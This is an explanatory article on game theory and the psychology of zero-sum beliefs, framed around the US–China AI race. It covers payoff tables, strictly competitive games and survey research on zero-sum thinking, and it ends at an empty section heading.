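# Zero-sum thinking and the AI race

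## Zero-sum, strictly competitive and general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess is the usual example. The term comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, but in ordinary speech it has come to mean almost any rivalry with a winner and a loser. Many officials and executives talk about artificial intelligence (AI) as this kind of rivalry, above all between the United States and China.

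President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins". Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes this remark and one by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Critics reply that both countries could lose, as in the Bangor Daily News opinion piece *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026). Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions the assumption that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to settle the contest. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, doubts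 that the race has a finish line and expects both countries to share the risk of systems going rogue.

This disagreement is partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about what kind of game the rivals are playing. Game theorists have exact terms for the different kinds of games.

### Reading a payoff table

A description of a game lists the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number for how much a player wants an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, such as money, safety, pride and other people. The payoffs below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics. Row and Column each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other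 will do. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular strategy of the other player. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is Row's best reply in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for Column. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, both players defect and get 1, although both would get 2 if they both cooperated.

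Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects but can convict them only of a minor offence. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free while the partner gets a very heavy sentence; if both inform, both get a moderate one. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by informing, so both inform and spend more time in prison than if both had kept quiet.

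### Zero-sum and strictly competitive games

For a zero-sum game, the economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, took the case of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. They are on separate trains, out of touch, and each has to choose whether to get off at the next station. Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one. With a prize of 1 and a loss of 1, the table looks like this:

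| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Holmes stays on** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero. If both men receive an extra 1 whatever happens, the payoffs add up to 2 and the game is constant-sum instead of zero-sum, but neither man has any reason to act differently. If Moriarty's original payoffs are instead multiplied by ten, the sums become 9 or −9. The game is then not even constant-sum, but both men want exactly what they wanted before, because a scale of preference has no natural unit. A forum post, *zero sum is a misnomer*, concludes that the sum is the wrong thing to look at. If one plots each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis, the points lie on a straight line sloping downwards, whatever the change of scale.

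Strict competition is the same idea without the adding up. A two-player game is strictly competitive if any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. In symbols, for any two outcomes σ and τ, player 1 likes σ at least as much as τ exactly when player 2 likes τ at least as much as σ:

u₁(σ) ≥ u₁(τ) if and only if u₂(σ) ≤ u₂(τ).

For decades textbook writers disagreed about whether strictly competitive games were a wider class than zero-sum games. The game theorist Robert Aumann asserted in 1987, without proof, that they were not. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave two proofs in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009). If A is the table of Row's gains and B is the table of Column's losses, then in a strictly competitive game B = λA + μ in every cell, where λ is a positive constant and μ is any constant. Column's losses are therefore Row's gains on a different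 scale, and a change of scale turns the game into a zero-sum one.

One of the two proofs needs only simple ideas. It starts by rescaling both tables so that their entries run from 0 to 1. Strict competition forces the tables to reach 1 in the same cells, and 0 in the same cells. If the tables differ elsewhere, some cell has the widest gap between them. The players can randomize their choices to mix a cell worth 1 with a cell worth 0, in proportions that give Row the same expected payoff as the widest-gap cell. Row is then indifferent between the mixture and that cell, so Column must be too, and the gap in the mixture must equal the widest gap. But the gap in the mixture is an average over several cells, one of which has no gap, so it must be smaller. This is a contradiction, so the rescaled tables are identical. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser,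 2024) extends the result from games with finitely many actions to a much wider class.

Both the proof and the definition depend on chance. Players may choose at random, so the condition has to hold for gambles as well as for definite outcomes. Khan and colleagues warn that a game can satisfy it for definite outcomes but fail it once gambles are included. Suppose two rivals can either split a prize or let one take it all. Splitting is worth 6 to each, while letting one take it all is worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The rivals rank the three definite outcomes in exactly opposite orders. But a coin toss for the whole prize is worth only 5 to each, so both prefer the split, and the condition fails.

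A game is therefore not strictly competitive if both players rank one possible outcome below another. One such pair of outcomes is enough, even if the players disagree about everything else. A contest over AI would meet this condition if both sides ranked a shared catastrophe below some other possible outcome (a payoff table for the AI race comes later). The test does not show whether the players will avoid the outcome they both rank lower.

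### Where cooperation is easy, hard or unwanted

In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant. The term covers very different situations, including the five small games in the table. Each cell again gives Row's payoff first. The last column lists the Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Row defects | Both defect | Equilibria |
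|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | Both cooperate |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | Exactly one defects |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Both defect |
| Deadlock | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | Both defect |

None of the five games is strictly competitive, since each has a pair of outcomes that both players rank the same way. In harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) gives the example of two governments of convinced free traders, which need no treaty because each would keep its borders open even if the other closed its own.

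Deadlock is at the opposite end. Each player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Oye adds that even one player with this preference rules out a mutual gain from cooperation, and that if the United States and the Soviet Union had both preferred an arms race to arms control, conflict would have been inevitable. The payoff tables for deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in that the 1s and 2s are swapped. Both players defect in both games, so an observer cannot tell from a race alone whether the rivals would both rather stop together or both prefer to race. Oye passes on the advice of a colleague, Harrison Wagner, to suspect deadlock first when one sees conflict, before asking why the parties failed to act on a common interest. Showing that a race is not zero-sum is therefore not enough to show that the rivals should make a deal.

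In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With the payoffs in the table, a stag is worth 4 to each, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Each hunter does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but may doubt that the other will. If p is the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag, joining in is worth 4p on average, which is more than the hare is worth only if p is above three quarters. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a version with two generals. Peace on both sides is worth 4 to each and war on both sides 2, while a general who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and the neighbour gets 0. Schelling thought that rational players who were sure of each other's payoffs would most plausibly settle on peace, a view that other game theorists dispute, but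 he also thought that a little nervousness could spread until it destroyed the peace. He gave the example of a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other, where cooperating means swerving. The worst outcome for both is that neither swerves, but each would prefer that the other did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences models a territorial dispute between two countries as a game of Chicken, and notes how easily it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If a country would rather go to war than stand by while the other mobilises, both mobilise.

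Payoffs can also shift to favor cooperation. Bruns (2018), in a paper on managing shared resources, traced how switches in the ranking of outcomes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game without conflict. With the numbers above, suppose that exploiting a cooperative partner comes to be worth 2, and mutual cooperation 3 to each player. Nobody now gains by cheating a cooperator, so the game is a stag hunt. If the payoffs of 0 and 1 also change places, cooperating alone becomes better than mutual defection, and cooperating is then best whatever the other player does.

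The prisoner's dilemma itself is less hopeless when the same players meet again and again with no known end. Say that each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who cheats gets 3 once instead of 2, and after that 1 in every round instead of 2. If a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ lies between 0 and 1, keeping faith pays at least as well as cheating when

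2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which comes to δ ≥ ½. Players who give the next round at least half the weight of the present one can sustain cooperation without a court or a police force. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, this becomes harder when there are many players, when they meet seldom, when the horizon is short, or when each sees the others' moves only after a delay. A contest that one side can win for good is an extreme case, since it has no later rounds in which the loser could punish anybody.

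### Mixed motives

Schelling, writing during the first nuclear arms race, objected to treating zero-sum games as the normal case and all others as exceptions. He described a scale that runs from pure conflict to pure coordination, in which the players rank all outcomes identically and only need to coordinate their choices. Holmes and Moriarty would be playing a pure coordination game if both were rewarded for getting off at the same station. Between the two extremes are what Schelling called mixed-motive games. Holmes and Moriarty would be playing one if both gained by meeting, but Holmes gained more at one station and Moriarty at another. Wars, strikes and negotiations are mixed-motive games. In Schelling's view, the interests of two enemies are completely opposed only in a war of extermination, and "winning" a conflict ordinarily means doing well by one's own values, which may involve a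 bargain with the adversary.

In a mixed-motive game, conflict and common interest are inseparable. When two trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, another of Schelling's examples, the drivers compete for the road and fear a crash at the same time. This had not been obvious to John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become Britain's defence minister, and whose visit Schelling recalled in the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests, but until he read the book he had assumed that those interests were separable from the conflict.

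### Playing safe

A maximin strategy is the one whose worst possible result is least bad. For Holmes, it is to toss a coin. If he decides to get off and Moriarty guesses this, Holmes loses, but if he lets the coin decide, his average payoff is 0 whatever Moriarty does. Moriarty can also hold Holmes to 0 by tossing a coin. The most that Holmes can guarantee himself is therefore also the most that Moriarty has to allow him. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies (the minimax theorem). Holmes gives up nothing by preparing for the worst against a competent opponent, because his worst result is Moriarty's best and such an opponent will aim for it.

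The argument holds only for two players. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, studied networks of players whose payoffs add up to zero across the network, and found that equilibrium strategies need not be maximin and equilibrium payoffs need not be unique. With three or more players, two of them can also gain together at the expense of a third, so alliances are possible even when all payoffs add up to zero.

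Outside zero-sum games, maximin play can leave both players worse off than they could have been. In the stag hunt, the maximin strategy is to hunt hare, which guarantees 3, while hunting stag can yield 4 but risks 0. Two maximin players therefore get 3 each when they could both have had 4. Each guards against being abandoned by the other, but the other has no incentive to do that, since a hunter who abandons the stag also drops from 4 to 3. Hare may still be the right choice if the chance that the partner stays is below three quarters, but a maximin player chooses it without estimating that chance.

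Playing safe means defecting in some games and cooperating in others. In the prisoner's dilemma it means defecting, because the worst payoff from defecting is 1 and the worst from cooperating is 0. In chicken it means swerving, because driving on may end in a crash. A player who fears the worst outcome will press ahead if being exploited by the rival is worse than a collision, and hold back if the collision is worse.

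Talk also has a different value in the two kinds of game. Promises and threats have no role in the theory of zero-sum games, as Schelling pointed out, because any message that helps one player must hurt the other, who can protect himself by ignoring it and playing minimax. In the hunters' game an assurance can be worth believing, because a hunter who means to take the hare gets 3 whatever the other does and gains nothing by lying. An assurance from one of the generals is less credible, because a general who plans to attack gets 3 if his neighbour believes in peace and only 2 if the neighbour is ready for him, so he gains by promising peace.

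## Zero-sum beliefs and when they are mistaken

People act on what they believe the payoffs are, and those beliefs can be wrong. A zero-sum belief is the belief that one party's gains come at another's expense. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) reviews the research on such beliefs, and its definition leaves open whether they are true. A zero-sum bias is a zero-sum belief about a situation that is not zero-sum. A chess player who thinks only one side can win has a zero-sum belief but not a bias, because chess is zero-sum. An American who thinks every Chinese advance in AI is an American loss also has a zero-sum belief, but calling it a bias would require knowing the actual payoffs.

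Researchers seldom know whether a zero-sum belief is mistaken. Surveys about trade or immigration record what people think but don't establish whether they are right. Most of the evidence for bias comes from a few experiments in which the researchers know the right answer, or come close to knowing it.

### A view of life or a view of one subject

Some people seem to see most of life as a contest. Psychologists measure this general zero-sum belief with the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, a questionnaire that asks how far people agree with statements such as "Life is like a tennis game—a person wins only when others lose". *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game*, which compares answers from 43 countries, reports that the scale has the same structure for whole countries as for individuals, so a country's outlook can also be described as more or less zero-sum. According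 to Davidai and Tepper, countries with a more zero-sum outlook spend more of their budgets on the military and have fewer civil liberties, though comparing countries does not show whether the outlook came before or after these conditions.

Other zero-sum beliefs concern a single domain, such as immigration, trade, corporate profits or even love (some people think one can fully love only one person at a time). Someone may think that taxes only move money from some people to others without thinking that the economy as a whole is zero-sum. Davidai and Tepper think the two kinds of belief probably reinforce each other, since a general outlook makes people notice the competitive side of any situation, and several particular beliefs may add up to a general outlook. But a particular belief can also change on its own. When men perceive discrimination against men, they believe more strongly that women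 gain at men's expense, but their general belief about society doesn't change.

### Limited good and the fixed pie

The idea of a general zero-sum outlook goes back to the anthropologist George Foster, who in 1965 described an "image of limited good" to explain economic beliefs and social relations in rural Mexico. In this view, there is only so much wealth, and effort and exchange move it around without adding to it. The outlook can be accurate. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* that where land and livestock are limited and technology hardly changes, a larger field for one family usually means a smaller one for another. They add that such an outlook can outlive the conditions that made it accurate, which they call cultural mismatch.

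Negotiation researchers similarly found that negotiators tend to assume a fixed pie, meaning that whatever one side wins the other must give up, even when a better deal for both exists. Suppose Ann and Bob have to settle two issues. The first is worth 8 points to Ann and 2 to Bob, and the second is worth 2 to Ann and 8 to Bob. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points. If Ann gets her way on the first and Bob on the second, each gets 8. The pie would be fixed only if both cared about the two issues in the same proportions. For example, if each issue were worth 5 points to each of them, every settlement would give them 10 points in total, making the game constant-sum.

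A negotiator who thinks the pie is fixed has no reason to ask what the other side cares about most. Ann and Bob then settle for 5 each and can't learn from the result that they could have had 8. The mistake is also hard for the other side to correct, because negotiators who make it tend to discount advantageous offers from the other party.

### Expecting a shortage of good marks

Some goods are in fixed supply. Smithson and Shou, in *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements* (2016), give the example of a cake, where a larger piece for a sibling leaves less for oneself. A psychologist at the University of Guelph noticed his two children quarrelling over slices of apple as if the supply were fixed, although there were eleven more apples in the kitchen. In 2010 he introduced the term zero-sum bias and reported three experiments on whether students make the same mistake about marks.

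Marks were a good test of mistaken zero-sum beliefs because Guelph forbids teachers to grade on a curve, which means ranking students against each other and giving out a set number of As and Bs. Each student's work is marked against a fixed standard, so one student's A doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of getting one. In the first experiment, 556 undergraduates read about a course in which 20 students each give a presentation, then guessed the last student's mark after seeing the other 19. Half saw mostly high marks, and half saw marks spread evenly around the middle. With a fixed standard, a run of high marks suggests a generous marker or an easy task, so the sensible prediction is another high mark.

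The second experiment replaced the high marks with mostly low ones. In the third, everybody saw mostly high marks, but half of the students first read a reminder that the university does not grade on a curve. The published test statistics allow one to work out how many students made each prediction:

| Marks already given | Students | Predicted A or B | Predicted D or F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | 278 | 50% | 24% |
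| Evenly spread | 278 | 72% | 4% |
| Mostly low | 154 | 55% | 15% |
| Evenly spread | 154 | 70% | 4% |
| Mostly high, no reminder | 184 | 47% | 22% |
| Mostly high, with reminder | 184 | 59% | 8% |

After many high marks, students predicted a low one, but after many low marks their predictions went down rather than up. Marks do usually bunch around the middle, as the experimenter conceded, which could justify the first prediction. However, a student who was only expecting the usual spread should have predicted a high mark after many low ones. The students behaved as if only high marks could run out.

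The effect is clear, but only a minority of students showed it. Half of the students who saw mostly high marks still predicted an A or a B, and the extra predictions of D and F came from about one student in five. The reminder removed most of these extra predictions. Some students may have forgotten the policy or never given it much thought.

The students who expected a lower grade for the twentieth presenter would have been right if the class had been graded on a curve. If a teacher can give only five As and five of the first nineteen presenters have already received them, the twentieth cannot get one. The students' prediction was a bias because Guelph did not grade on a curve.

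### Buying and selling

Economists usually assume that a voluntary purchase benefits both sides. A customer who pays $8 for a bottle of olive oil presumably wants the oil more than the $8, and the grocer wants the $8 more than the oil. For *Win–Win Denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021) ran four main studies and eight supplementary ones in which people read about simple exchanges like this one and judged whether each party ended up better or worse off. People often denied that both sides had gained, and they consistently thought buyers less likely to benefit than sellers.

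The supplement to *Win–Win Denial* gives average ratings for each purchase in the first study, where a positive number means that a party is better off:

| Purchase | Buyer | Seller | Both gain | Seller gains, buyer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive oil, $8 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 46.5% | 34.9% |
| Toyota, $33,000 | −0.02 | 3.09 | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Chocolate bar, $2 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 46.5% | 27.9% |
| Shirt, $30 | 0.42 | 2.16 | 53.5% | 38.4% |
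| Haircut, $15 | 1.10 | 1.92 | 60.5% | 19.8% |

People judged that both sides gained about half of the time, and that the seller won and the buyer lost between a fifth and two fifths of the time. The two average ratings did not come close to adding up to zero for any of the five purchases. On average, people thought the sale of the Toyota created a good deal of value and the dealer got all of it. They denied that both sides gained, but their ratings were not zero-sum.

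Whether they were mistaken depends on the purchase. The economists' assumption is safest for a haircut or a chocolate bar, where buyers know what they are getting. It is not obviously a mistake to imagine that Sam overpaid for a car. But Davidai and Tepper mention two further results that do suggest a misunderstanding. People are less likely to see a loser when two parties barter goods than when one of them pays money, although the logic of the exchange is the same. They are also less likely to see one after being prompted to think about the two parties' different preferences. Many people seem to notice the money the buyer spends but forget why the buyer wanted the goods.

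Part of a purchase is zero-sum. Once Sam and the dealer both want the sale to go through, every dollar off the price is a dollar less for the dealer. The purchase as a whole is a mixed-motive game in Schelling's sense, because both sides gain from the sale but compete over the price. Someone who thinks only about the haggling will see a winner and a loser.

### Left and right

American liberals and conservatives both think in zero-sum terms, but about different things. *The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019) reports six studies with 3,223 participants. In one, which used answers from 2,128 Americans in the World Values Survey, the further left people placed themselves, the more they favoured the statement that people can get rich only at the expense of others over the statement that wealth can grow until there is enough for everyone. In an online experiment with 199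 people, half answered questions about wealth and half about race and gender, such as whether less discrimination against minorities means more against whites. More conservative participants showed less zero-sum thinking about wealth (a correlation of −0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1) and much more about race and gender (0.61).

To explain the pattern, Davidai and Ongis argue that conservatives tend to see one side's gain as another's loss when somebody challenges the status quo, and liberals when somebody upholds it. They tested this by varying which group gained. Some of 296 participants judged statements such as the claim that the easier it is for black students to get into college, the harder it becomes for white students. Others judged the same statements with the groups swapped. Conservatives agreed more than liberals with the first version (a correlation of 0.35 with conservatism) and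 less with the second (−0.33). In a similar experiment about wages and profits, the correlation was 0.44 when employees demanded more and −0.17 when employers did, though the latter was not statistically significant.

College admission is a useful test because we know something about the payoffs. A college with 1,000 places cannot admit one more student from any group without admitting one fewer from the others, so a participant thinking of one such college should agree with both versions of the statement. A participant thinking of higher education as a whole, where more colleges can be built, has reason to reject both. It is hard to think of a view of the facts that would make one version true and the other false, so the split between liberals and conservatives is evidence of one-sided judgment even though we cannot say which answer is correct. However, each participant saw only one version,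 so the inconsistency shows up only between groups.

Davidai and Ongis ran a further study to check whether liberals were just supporting black Americans, or doubted that black Americans had made much progress at all. Participants judged statements that the political influence of black Americans had grown, with or without the addition that it had grown at the expense of white Americans. Ideology predicted agreement when the statement included this addition (0.305) but hardly at all when it did not (0.062). Some people may still have agreed with a zero-sum statement without believing it, because it makes a good argument for their side. Davidai and Ongis said that they could not separate this from sincere belief. About 73% of the liberals and 57% of the conservatives followed the pattern for their side, so a large minority of each group did not.

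### Family history

Chinoy and colleagues ran the largest survey on the subject, questioning about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with four statements, one each about ethnic groups in the United States, citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade, and income classes. According to each statement, when one party does better, the other is generally worse off as a result. Chinoy and colleagues use "zero-sum" loosely to include negative-sum cases, in which the loser loses more than the winner gains.

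Answers to the four questions were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.57. The researchers therefore combined them into one index from 0 to 1 using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation. The index captured a little over half of the variation. This supports the idea of a general zero-sum outlook, but it leaves plenty of room for beliefs about particular subjects. Even the two most closely related questions share only about a third of their variation. Democrats, for instance, gave more zero-sum answers than Republicans about ethnic groups, trade and income, while Republicans gave more about citizenship, which fits what Davidai and Ongis found.

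The survey also covered respondents' parents and grandparents, and the experience of the family turned out to matter:

* Upward mobility went with less zero-sum thinking. Respondents rated their household's income against that of other families on a five-step scale, for the present and for their childhood, and did the same for earlier generations. Each step up from parents to respondent went with a score about 0.022 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation.
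* Immigrants scored 0.47 on average, their children and grandchildren 0.51, and everybody else 0.52.
* Black respondents had the highest average score of any racial group. Those who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.02 higher than those who did not. Among white respondents the difference was 0.14, but only about 6% of them reported such an ancestor, and the researchers counted indentured servants and prisoners in concentration camps as well as victims of chattel slavery.

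People's outlook may affect how well off they remember their grandparents being, so Chinoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure of mobility based on each generation's occupations, and the relation held. They also reworded the zero-sum questions, in case some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and their main results did not change. These checks make the associations more believable, but they cannot prove that family experience caused the beliefs.

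Older Americans are less zero-sum than younger ones. This might be an effect of ageing, or it might be that older people grew up when incomes were rising faster. The two explanations are hard to separate using data from one country, so Chinoy and colleagues turned to the World Values Survey, which includes people of the same age who grew up under very different conditions. At a given age, people whose countries grew faster during their first twenty years were less zero-sum. But the effect is small. Somebody who grew up with annual growth of 5% instead of none would score about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey also included only one question on zero-sum thinking, about getting rich at others' expense. When the researchers asked Americans both this question and the four questions in their own index, the correlation between the two measures was just 0.18. Growth in childhood may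 well explain part of the age gap, but this is weak evidence that it explains all of it.

This survey is in some tension with the claim that people think in zero-sum terms when it benefits them. People with a zero-sum outlook were more likely to favour redistribution even if they had high incomes, and the link between the outlook and support for gender equality was stronger among men than among women. If the outlook served people's material interests, one would expect the opposite. Davidai and Ongis meant a different benefit, the comfort of keeping one's political convictions intact, and the two results are compatible if convictions matter more than money.

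### Threat, scarcity and lack of deliberation

Davidai and Tepper group the causes of zero-sum beliefs as threat, scarcity and a lack of deliberation. People under threat are more inclined to think that others gain at their expense. Negotiators who expect a competitive counterpart assume a fixed pie more often than those who expect a friendly one, and employees who work under domineering bosses come to see success as zero-sum. People are also more inclined to see a rival's gains as zero-sum than their own.

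Scarcity, whether real or perceived, also makes people think in more zero-sum terms. In experiments, people became more zero-sum after reading gloomy economic forecasts or comparing themselves with financially successful people. A familiar case of imagined scarcity is the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work. Anyone who believes this will conclude that immigrants who find jobs take them from other people.

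The role of deliberation is easiest to see in trade. Explaining that imports send money abroad takes one short sentence, but explaining that some of the money returns as investment, and that cheaper goods leave consumers with more to spend at home, takes several. People think about profits in less zero-sum terms after being prompted to consider how companies and customers affect each other over time. Negotiators are less likely to assume a fixed pie when they expect to have to explain their reasoning, or when they deal with several parties at once. People with training in economics are also less likely to think that trade or immigration hurts the economy, but this is weaker evidence because people who choose to study economics may already differ from others.

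Deliberation corrects zero-sum beliefs only when mutual gain is possible. A student at a university that grades on a curve would become more zero-sum by thinking harder about the marking rules. People who feel threatened may be imagining the threat, but a recession does make jobs scarcer. An employee who becomes more suspicious of ambitious colleagues in a downturn is therefore partly responding to the facts. An experiment in which a gloomy forecast raises zero-sum beliefs shows that people respond to scarcity, but not that they overreact to it.

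One evolutionary explanation for why people so readily hold zero-sum beliefs is that our ancestors competed within small groups for food and status, so they benefited from watching what others were getting. Davidai and Tepper find this plausible but incomplete, because it cannot explain why zero-sum beliefs about trade rise and fall over the years, or why people are less likely to see barter as zero-sum than shopping, even though barter is closer to ancestral exchange. The psychologist who ran the experiments on marks also leaned towards an evolutionary explanation, but said his results were not enough to establish it, since his students had also grown up competing with their peers for a limited number of good careers.

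*The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which some people lean towards believing that the world is zero-sum, others lean towards believing that both sides can gain, and a belief spreads if it makes its holders better off. When people meet at random, the more accurate belief drives out the less accurate one. False beliefs can survive if people mostly meet like-minded people or conform to those around them, and leaders can benefit from keeping like-minded followers apart from everyone else. The model suggests how a zero-sum bias could last, but finding out whether a real group's belief is false requires separate evidence.

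### Trade and a stagnant economy

In Chinoy and colleagues' survey, the zero-sum answer is to agree that when one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less. Most economists would call this wrong as a general rule, because countries trade to get goods more cheaply than they could make them, and both can do so at once. But even when both countries gain, their interests conflict over how to divide the gains. The psychologist at Guelph wrote that some trades in history have had a loser, and warned that publicity about zero-sum bias could lead people to dismiss accurate zero-sum conclusions. Past agreements alone cannot establish that a new trade agreement will benefit both sides, so anyone who defends one should argue that this particular agreement probably will.

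A stagnant economy is closer to zero-sum than a growing one. If total income stays at 100 from one year to the next, nobody's income can rise unless somebody else's falls, whereas if it grows to 102, everyone can have more. People who grew up in a stagnant economy and believe that the rich get richer at the expense of others may have drawn a fair conclusion from what they saw. The same may be true of the descendants of enslaved people, whose ancestors lived under a system that Chinoy and colleagues call fully zero-sum, or arguably negative-sum. Their survey can link such experience to beliefs, but it does not measure how zero-sum today's economy is, so it cannot show which respondents are biased.

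In their findings, the whole effect of mobility came from families that had risen, whose members were less zero-sum. Surprisingly, downward mobility had no significant relation to the belief. Respondents compared their families with others of the same period, so rising meant moving up relative to other people. Most of these people were probably also richer than their parents in absolute terms, which would explain why they see room for everyone to gain. But not everyone can rise in the ranking, and some of the people least inclined to think that one family's gain is another's loss have moved up by overtaking someone else.

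## What people believe about a rival's gains

People who see a rivalry as zero-sum often see it that way in only one direction. In seven studies, Roberts and Davidai (2022), *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found that people more readily believe that others succeed at their expense than that they succeed at others' expense. Davidai and Tepper give "A stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy" as a sample survey statement about rivalry between countries. Americans tended to think that the United States loses when China gains, but that the whole world, including China, gains when the United States does.

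Roberts and Davidai found the same pattern in other rivalries. Republicans and Democrats each thought the other party's success benefits only its own voters, while their own party's success benefits everyone. Negotiators thought that the other side wanted to gain at their expense, but that they themselves wanted the best deal for everyone. The pattern appeared whether the same people judged both sides or different people judged each side.

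### Why a zero-sum relation cannot be one-sided

Someone who thinks that the United States loses whenever China gains cannot consistently think that American success makes China better off, because both countries would then gain from the same event.

The two beliefs could both be roughly true if they describe different events. Perhaps China grows mainly by copying American products, which hurts American companies, while the United States grows mainly by inventing things the Chinese can buy. In that case, the relation between the countries would not be zero-sum. This defence is weaker for political parties. Republicans think a Republican success benefits Democratic voters, and Democrats think it doesn't, so at least one side must be wrong.

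Roberts and Davidai also found that the asymmetry disappears when people judge the relationship between two other parties, as when an American compares two foreign countries. Feeling threatened by a country, a political party or a colleague made people more likely to believe that the other gained at their expense, but did not change how much they thought their own gains hurt the other. Reassuring people about their own side's strengths eliminated the asymmetry.

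Tolkin's *A Constant Competition*, a paper on sport and zero-sum thinking, offers a simpler explanation. People care more about losses than about equal gains, so Americans react more strongly to a statement in which America loses. This fits the finding about other people's rivalries, but a constant dislike of losses would not by itself explain why reassurance removes the effect. Whichever explanation is right, a survey that asks only whether Chinese gains hurt Americans will find more zero-sum thinking than one that also asks whether American gains hurt Chinese people. Tolkin therefore left the groups unnamed in his own questions.

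One-sided beliefs can make a rivalry worse. An American who thinks that American progress benefits China has no reason to expect the Chinese to feel threatened by it. If they respond by trying to catch up, he may mistake a defensive reaction for hostility. Chinese people who believe the same about China's progress may misread American reactions in the same way.

### Guessing what other people believe

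People can also misjudge how zero-sum other people's beliefs are. Yang, Liu and Chen (2025) tested this in *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs*, using 12 studies with 2,615 participants. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. In seven of the studies, which used different designs and measures, people overestimated how zero-sum others' beliefs were.

Two more studies suggest that people make this mistake because they think of others in the abstract, as agents who care only about themselves. In the last three studies, participants who overestimated other people's zero-sum beliefs cooperated less, both in abstract games and in more everyday situations. Yang and colleagues suggest that telling people what others really think might correct the mistake and make them more cooperative.

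If participants were embarrassed to admit their own zero-sum beliefs, the measured gap between what people believe and what others think they believe would be too large. Yang and colleagues found that people overestimate others' zero-sum beliefs with both implicit and explicit measures, so embarrassment is less likely to explain the whole effect.

Outside observers can also be too pessimistic about what others will do. In an experiment described in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, strangers talked to each other and then played a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in 136 of 206 decisions (66%). People who watched videos of the conversations significantly underestimated how many players would cooperate, but people who had taken part in the conversations did not. The most accurate guesses about a pair came from the third person in the conversation, who had met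 both players but was not affected by their choices toward each other.

However, people sometimes expect too much cooperation. For *Nudging Cooperation in a Crowd Experiment*, researchers described a group game to 81 people, who expected on average that 29.7% of the players would cooperate in the first round. Almost nobody did, although cooperation would have earned the players the most money. These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because people may think in less zero-sum terms than others suppose and still compete in a game. Evidence that a rival is less zero-sum than its reputation therefore does not show that the rival will cooperate.

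### A stag hunt between two friendly countries

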